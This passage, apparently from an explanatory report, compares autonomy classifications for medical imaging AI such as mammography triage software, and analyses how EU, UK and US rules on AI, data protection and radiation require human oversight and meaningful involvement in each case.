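| Moves high-scoring mammograms to the front of the list | Two | Augmentative | Autonomous decision |
| Replaces the second reader | One | Autonomous, Level I | Assistive |
| Closes normal cases unread | None | Autonomous, Level II or III | Autonomous decision |

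The two schemes agree on the first and last modes but classify the middle two in nearly opposite ways. When the software reorders the list, its output is a score, which the AMA would probably classify as augmentative, though it might decide that a place in a queue contributes too little to patient management to qualify. Under Lyell's scheme, the device is autonomous because the software has made the triage decision by itself.

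When the software replaces the second reader, it outputs "recall" or "no recall". That is an interpretation with a recommended action, so it fits the AMA's autonomous category. Lyell's scheme gives more weight to the clinicians' role. A radiologist reads the same mammogram and clinicians settle disagreements at a consensus meeting, so assistive is the closest fit, though an imperfect one because the software's "no recall" also replaces a second human opinion.

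The AMA's first version might have put the replacement reader in a different category too. Under that version, an autonomous service did not require a physician's interpretation and report, but here a radiologist still has to provide both. Someone could reasonably have called the service augmentative then and autonomous now, without any change to the software or the programme.

A patient cannot tell from either scheme's labels whether a radiologist looked at her mammogram. In both the AMA's scheme and Lyell's, "autonomous" covers one mode with a radiologist and one without, but the mode with a radiologist differs between the two schemes.

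### What the driving levels measure

People who write about medical autonomy often borrow from driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 for no driving automation to 5 for full automation. The levels apply to the feature the driver has engaged, so a single car can operate at several levels, and the popular phrase "a Level 3 car" misuses the term.

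SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) gives the example of a car with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking. The four features may share much of their hardware and software. This example closely resembles the mammography program with four modes, and it supports the view that a product has no single level of autonomy.

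According to SAE International, a manufacturer assigns a driving feature's level based on how it designed the feature, regardless of what the driver actually does, and no practical set of tests could establish the level conclusively. A driver who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is engaged is still responsible for taking over when the car signals. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even if a test driver supervises it throughout.

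If the same approach were applied to medicine, a chest X-ray program designed to close normal cases would keep its level in a trial where radiologists checked all of its reports. A reading aid would also keep its level if radiologists stopped reading the cases it tagged "normal". The driving levels therefore describe an intended division of work, much as a regulator's authorisation does, and do not record departures from it. This is useful because a person who neglects a duty still has it. But someone investigating a missed cancer needs to know both who should have read the mammogram and whether that person did.

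Even the intended division of work can't be determined from the machine alone. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, which developed a method for assigning the SAE levels, notes that researchers need the manufacturer's description of proper usage to classify a feature correctly.

SAE International also handles alerts differently from Lyell's group. The 2021 edition of its driving automation taxonomy excludes systems that only warn the driver about hazards, because they don't take over any of the driving or change the driver's role. By that reasoning, ContaCT would have no autonomy level.

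### Several dimensions instead of one level

Researchers keep proposing new scales for medicine. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) uses levels from 0 to 5. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels for medical agents, and *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has four for systems in registered trials. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, proposes six for dental software. The level numbers have little in common across these scales, as the meaning of "Level 1" shows.

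| Scheme | What its Level 1 means |
|---|---|
| AMA | The software recommends a diagnosis or management, and a physician accepts or rejects it |
| *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* | The AI makes recommendations, and a human makes all decisions |
| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | An assistant makes the clinician more efficient without deciding anything independently |
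| *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* | The system runs silently and does not influence care |
| Shujaat | The software marks findings or saves time, without independent judgement |

The first two rows describe almost the same arrangement. The AMA calls it autonomous, while *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* labels it "AI as a tool". Shujaat would put it at Level 2, which he calls advisory. A hospital manager who read that a product was "Level 1" would learn almost nothing without knowing which scheme the writer used.

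Some of this year's proposals try to avoid the problem by reporting several things separately. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 8,532 registered studies and records each system's autonomy level separately from its position in the workflow. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* uses four dimensions: how far the workflow can proceed without input, what a robot can do, what the AI can recommend, and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable.

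Shujaat classifies each function of a product separately, using five factors: the system's ability to act, the authority people have delegated to it, the oversight it needs, the conditions in which it operates, and the clinical risk. In implant surgery, for example, software that outlines the anatomy for a dentist's approval is at Level 2, and a robot that guides the drill along an approved path is at Level 3. A single level for the whole product would overstate the autonomy of the first function or understate that of the second.

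These descriptions are more informative, but they haven't removed the disagreement. Both Shujaat and *Toward Autonomous Clinics* still combine their dimensions into an overall level. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* places AI image pre-screening and workflow triage in its second-lowest level, assuming that a human confirms the result before anything important happens, whereas Lyell's group put triage products in its highest level. Shujaat also says that nobody has tested his framework or checked whether different people would assign the same levels.

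Scales that draw on robotics are also harder to apply to diagnosis. Shujaat's checklist includes whether the system can carry out a clinical action, a criterion that suits a device such as a drill. When mammography software closes a case unread, the danger comes from inaction, because no radiologist looks at the images and no one recalls the woman. A scale based mainly on actions could rate this as modest autonomy, although the software has made the final decision for that round of screening.

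### Whether a level belongs to the software

One side of the dispute holds that a level of autonomy is meaningless without a stated workflow. The mammography program's four modes are good evidence for this, since its output for a given mammogram could be the same whether it replaces the second reader or closes the case alone. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds a similar difficulty in European device law, which uses intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives it, although the software's practical influence depends on how people behave.

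The other side holds that the type of output and the fitness to work unsupervised are properties of the software. This view is also partly right. A program that only measures the volume of the heart cannot produce a diagnosis, however a hospital arranges its staff. Two mammography programs could both be used autonomously, in identical workflows where no radiologist reads the normal cases, and one could still be unsafe because it misses five times as many cancers as the other.

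A stable label also has practical advantages. An insurer that receives a claim can't check who was on duty at the time, and a hospital comparing products needs to know what they can do before it installs one. The AMA argues that stable terms help physicians understand how much oversight software needs, help insurers match payment to its clinical role and help regulators write lasting policy. The taxonomy has evidently been useful for writing codes. There was one AI-classified code when the panel first saw the taxonomy in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43 for the years 2021 to 2028.

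But a billing label can be stable without being attached to a product. When a practice changes who or what interprets its retinal photographs, it bills a different one of the three retinal codes, and the codes' definitions stay the same. An insurer can therefore pay correctly without deciding whether the software is inherently autonomous.

Fitness can also have a stable description if it includes the conditions. SAE International limits most driving features to an "operational design domain", such as certain roads or speeds. Shujaat adapts this into a "clinical operating domain", which covers the setting, patients, procedure, available image types and excluded cases. Stating these limits makes "fit to close normal cases" a testable claim about software. Otherwise, the claim could hold at one clinic and fail at another where the disease is more common.

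An unspecified level therefore still has some meaning. The AMA's term "autonomous" indicates that the software interprets its findings and recommends or starts an action. It doesn't indicate how much oversight a physician should provide, although the AMA cites the need to convey this as a reason for having stable terms. A single label would be wrong for some customers of a product with several authorised uses, such as Vara's.

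A description like this would be more useful to a hospital buying such a product: "Returns 'normal' or 'recall' for screening mammograms. Certified to close normal cases in organised screening, on the listed machines. Here, one radiologist reads every case." The first sentence describes the software, the second what the manufacturer has evidence and permission for, and the third the hospital. If the hospital stops having a radiologist read the normal cases, the use becomes autonomous, and only the third sentence changes.

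## What oversight rules require and what triggers them

The suggested description for a hospital buying mammography software ended with "Here, one radiologist reads every case." The hospital may not be free to change that practice, because laws on AI, data protection and radiation can all require human involvement. These laws apply under different conditions.

| Trigger | Rules | Does the trigger depend on whether a clinician reads the case? |
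|---|---|---|
| The device's risk class | EU AI Act | No |
| The way a clinic deploys the software, here on mammograms or other X-rays | US mammography rules, UK and EU radiation rules | No |
| The individual decision about a patient | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and its UK replacement | Yes |

### The AI Act and the risk class

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, so nearly all diagnostic software qualifies. Vara's software would be high-risk whether used for decision support or autonomous triage.

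These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028.

The same regulation exempts most products already on the market by then from the Act, unless their design changes significantly. Further units of the same model are also exempt, so a product with a fixed algorithm could stay outside the Act for years. A hospital that stopped reading the cases the product labels "normal" would change the workflow but not the design, so its decision alone would not seem to end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which should cover many public screening programmes.

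The duties could also change before they apply. According to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, kept both sets of rules. A separate revision of device law, proposed by the European Commission in December 2025, has reopened the question. It would move medical devices to another part of the Act's list of products, as St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*. The Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

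Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament still had to vote and then negotiate with the Council.

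### What manufacturers and hospitals must do

Article 14 of the Act places human oversight duties mainly on the provider, here the manufacturer. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital, or do both. Vara's automatic return to full reading would be a built-in safeguard, while an instruction that a radiologist must read every examination without a "normal" tag would be a measure for the hospital.

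The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor its operation for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation"
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

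Hospitals and screening programmes are deployers under the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out their duties. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. They can decide how to organise their own staff to carry out the manufacturer's oversight measures.

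Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The Act expressly requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias. But the hospital, as deployer, decides how many mammograms a radiologist must read in an hour, which probably affects the bias more than a warning in the manual does.

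Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, but no less than six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, because an interval cancer may appear two years after the software closed the case.

### Does monitoring the whole system count as oversight?

A screening programme might close mammograms that its software labels normal without anyone reading them, while a trained team monitors the recall rate, checks the software after equipment changes and can switch it off. The wording of Article 14 can be read either way on whether this is enough human oversight.

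The power to override an output in any particular situation suggests that oversight has to cover individual cases. A radiologist can't reverse a "normal" result she never sees, so this power has little practical value if the programme gives nobody an opportunity to look at closed cases.

On the other side, the Act requires that people be able to override an output, but not that they review every one. It also makes oversight depend on the system's "level of autonomy", which would be odd if every system needed a human decision in every case. The best evidence is Article 14's special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. This rule requires at least two people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The legislators could have required a similar check of each result for medical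 devices but did not.

Overall monitoring therefore probably counts as oversight, as long as someone can still review an individual case. For example, a programme could have a radiologist read any mammogram from a woman who reports a lump, along with a random sample of the rest.

However, random sampling is a weak way to find errors. An average PRAIM site would close about 1,080 examinations a month. If radiologists read 5% of them, or 54, and found cancers at PRAIM's rate of 0.17 per 1,000, they would find one cancer in about nine years. Even if cancers were ten times as common in the closed examinations, radiologists would find only one every 11 months. Pooling samples from 12 similar sites would shorten that interval to about one month, so a national programme can oversee the software much better than a single hospital. The Act nonetheless makes each deployer responsible for monitoring.

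### Solely automated decisions

The GDPR already applies, and its Article 22 covers decisions rather than devices. It gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Hannah van Kolfschooten, whose article on the GDPR provided the earlier skin-lesion example, examines what this right means for patients.

EU data-protection authorities interpret "solely" to mean that human involvement takes a decision outside the rule only if the involvement is meaningful and the person has the competence and authority to change the decision. By that standard, a general practitioner who passes on one line of text about a retinal photograph is hardly involved in the finding, although she may be involved in deciding what to do about it.

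A "normal" result clearly has a significant effect on a woman with a visible cancer, because it may delay her diagnosis by two years. It's less clear whether the result significantly affects the thousands of women whom the software correctly classifies as normal. Van Kolfschooten argues that even a correct classification of a skin lesion significantly affects the patient, because later treatment decisions depend on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to screening, where a normal result ends the investigation until the next round.

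Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The conditions are stricter for health data, which includes medical images. To use such data, a clinic needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. If the clinic relies on consent, the patient must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

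Consent is a weak basis for a screening programme. Consent has to be a real choice, so a woman who refuses should still be able to have her mammogram read by a radiologist. But the GDPR doesn't guarantee her an alternative, as van Kolfschooten points out, and patients may lack the information or the bargaining power to refuse. A law that authorises results no radiologist has read, and sets the conditions for them, would be a stronger basis.

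### SCHUFA and the referral score

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and gave this score to banks, which decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a bank drew strongly on it, and noted that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

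The judgment closed a gap in protection. If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, the applicant could not have used the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Suppose a company analyses retinal photographs, sends general practices a referral score between 0 and 1, and recommends referral above 0.5. The doctors almost always follow the recommendation. By analogy with SCHUFA, producing the score could count as the decision, even though a doctor signs each referral letter. Article 22 would then apply to the company as well, if it is legally responsible for the data processing as SCHUFA was. If the company only processes photographs on the practice's instructions, the practice remains responsible for both the score and the referral.

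Doctors can agree with a score in most cases without drawing strongly on it. Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 patients, and the final decision matches the score in 970 cases at both. In the first clinic, a family doctor sees only the score. In the second, an ophthalmologist grades the photographs before seeing the score. Her grade agrees with it in 960 cases, and she changes her mind in 10 of the other 40. The score therefore changed at most 10 decisions in the second clinic, but it may have determined nearly all of them in the first. A court that looked only at the 97% agreement would treat these two workflows as the same.

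Van Kolfschooten expects courts will need to assess medical cases one by one, because health professionals don't always follow software. The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, and it is uncertain how far the Court would extend it to a doctor who has examined the patient.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test in statute. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate personal characteristics such as health. A diagnostic score would probably count as profiling.

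The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept tight restrictions on those that use health data. As in the EU, a clinic generally needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest to make these decisions. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the government could decide how the rules apply to some medical uses without waiting for a court.

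The two tests will often agree, but the British one depends on what the person contributed to the decision, while the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the person relied on the score. A family doctor might discuss the result with each patient, check for other eye problems and still refer exactly those whom the software flags. She could argue that her involvement was meaningful under British law, but a patient could argue under SCHUFA that the score had decided the referral.

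### Rules that name a human reader

Some older rules require a human reader without mentioning AI, because rule-makers assumed a person would interpret every image. These rules apply whenever a clinic takes a certain kind of image, whatever software it uses.

In the United States, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Under the FDA's regulations, each examination must have a written report that names the interpreting physician. That physician needs a medical licence and specific training, and normally must interpret at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified.

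The FDA administers these rules and also authorises imaging software. Even if it authorised a program to close normal mammograms without a physician reading them, a mammography facility couldn't use the program that way, because the report would have no interpreting physician to name. Congress put the physician requirement in the statute, so the FDA probably couldn't remove it just by authorising a device.

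In Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 cover all medical X-rays and require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure. "Clinical evaluation" here means interpreting the image and its implications, not the manufacturer's review of evidence that has the same name in device law. Instead of a radiologist, an employer can authorise a trained radiographer to do the evaluation, or in some clinics the doctor who ordered the X-ray. The regulations assign these tasks to people, so on the usual reading, software can assist the evaluator but can't replace them.

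The EU's 2013 radiation directive is more open to interpretation. It requires every medical exposure to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes clinical evaluation of the outcome. This could mean that a practitioner has to look at each image, or that a practitioner can take responsibility for a protocol under which software evaluates the clearest cases. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so the answer may differ between countries.

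Vara's certificate for autonomous triage doesn't guarantee that a clinic can use the software that way. A national radiation rule can still require a person to evaluate the mammogram, and a screening guideline can require two readers.

None of these rules applies to photographs of the retina or skin lesions, which involve no X-rays, so IDx-DR and DERM could enter autonomous use without a conflict over who must interpret the exposure. This legal difference, which is unrelated to how well the software performs, is probably only part of the reason eye and skin products reached clinics early.

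### One mammogram under each rule

Suppose software classifies a woman's mammogram as normal and the programme sends her the result without a clinician looking at the images. Assume the software's authorisation allows this. The table shows how each rule would apply if she had the mammogram in the country where that rule applies.

| Rule | What triggers it here | Can the programme close the case unread? |
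|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | The software is a high-risk device | Probably, if trained staff monitor the software and can override or stop it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody is meaningfully involved in a decision that significantly affects her | Only with her explicit consent or a suitable law, plus safeguards |
| UK data-protection law | The same | Only on similar conditions |
| US mammography rules | A facility performs a mammogram | No, because a qualified physician must interpret it |
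| UK radiation rules | A clinic exposes her to X-rays | No, on the usual reading |
| EU radiation directive | A clinic exposes her to X-rays | Unclear, and dependent on national law |

A programme in an EU country could satisfy the AI Act and still break data-protection or radiation law. Even with a patient's valid consent to the automated decision, a British programme could need somebody to evaluate the X-ray, because consent doesn't remove the employer's duty.

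The rules also differ in what the woman must be told. The AI Act requires that people be told when they are subject to a high-risk system listed in its Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring but not medical devices as such. Its right to an explanation of individual decisions also excludes medical devices, according to van Kolfschooten. The GDPR fills some of the gap when its Article 22 applies, because the programme must then tell the woman about the automated decision, the logic involved and its likely consequences for her.

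### The same mammogram with a signature

The workflow could also include a radiologist who receives a list of 200 "normal" results at the end of the day. She clicks "approve all" without opening an image, and each report goes out with her name on it.

| Rule | On paper | In substance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A trained person oversees every result | The click adds nothing, although monitoring of the whole system may still be enough |
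| GDPR, Article 22 | A person made the decision, so the rule does not apply | The decision is still solely automated |
| UK data-protection law | A person was involved | The involvement was not meaningful |
| US mammography rules | The report names a qualified physician | The physician did not interpret the mammogram |
| UK radiation rules | The file contains a recorded evaluation | Nobody evaluated the image |
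| EU radiation directive | A practitioner has taken responsibility | It is still unclear whether that is enough without looking |

The signature appears to satisfy every rule, although it does not change the chance that anyone will notice a cancer. Under the GDPR, it may leave the woman worse off than an openly automated result would. If the programme treats the signature as a human decision, it won't ask for her consent or tell her that software decided, and she won't know that she can ask for a radiologist's review.

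An inspector could catch this radiologist by checking whether any images were opened in the viewer. A radiologist who opens each image for a few seconds is much harder to judge, because a quick reading can be careful or careless, as the PRAIM data showed. None of these rules sets a minimum reading time. A minimum would be easy to check, but it would force radiologists to linger over easy mammograms without ensuring that they looked properly at any.

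*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance with Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The "approve all" arrangement would pass a checklist that asked whether the hospital had assigned a qualified person, trained her and given her an override button, but it would fail an experiment that added mammograms with known cancers to the list.

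### Accountability without much accuracy

Defenders of rules that require a named reader can reply that the rules are meant to ensure accountability as well as accuracy. When a physician signs a report, the patient knows whose judgement to question. A hospital can retrain that physician, a licensing board can discipline her and a court can hold her liable, so she has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe arrangement. On this view, society may reasonably require a reader even if that reader finds only one extra cancer in thousands of mammograms.

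The American mammography rules support this reply because they require more than a signature. Each facility must compare biopsy results with the physicians' findings and analyse the outcomes for each physician and for the facility as a whole. If it learns that a former patient has breast cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms. A programme that dropped the named reader without replacing these checks would lose a way of finding and correcting mistakes.

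But accountability is fair only if the person could have changed the result. Suppose a radiologist approves 10,000 tagged mammograms without opening them. If between 0.2 and 0.85 per 1,000 show a visible cancer, the two values used earlier for PRAIM, she has signed off on two to nine missed cancers. She deserves blame if she chose not to look, but if the hospital gave her ten minutes for the whole list, her signature mainly shifts the blame from the managers who designed the workflow to an employee who couldn't make it safe.

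The reply therefore justifies requiring somebody to answer for each result, but it doesn't show that this person must always be a reader. Physicians could answer for the mammograms they read, and a named screening director could answer for the threshold and for the decision to leave the others unread. The law could also require the programme to audit the software as if it were another reader, by reviewing the earlier mammogram whenever a woman developed cancer after the software had closed her case.
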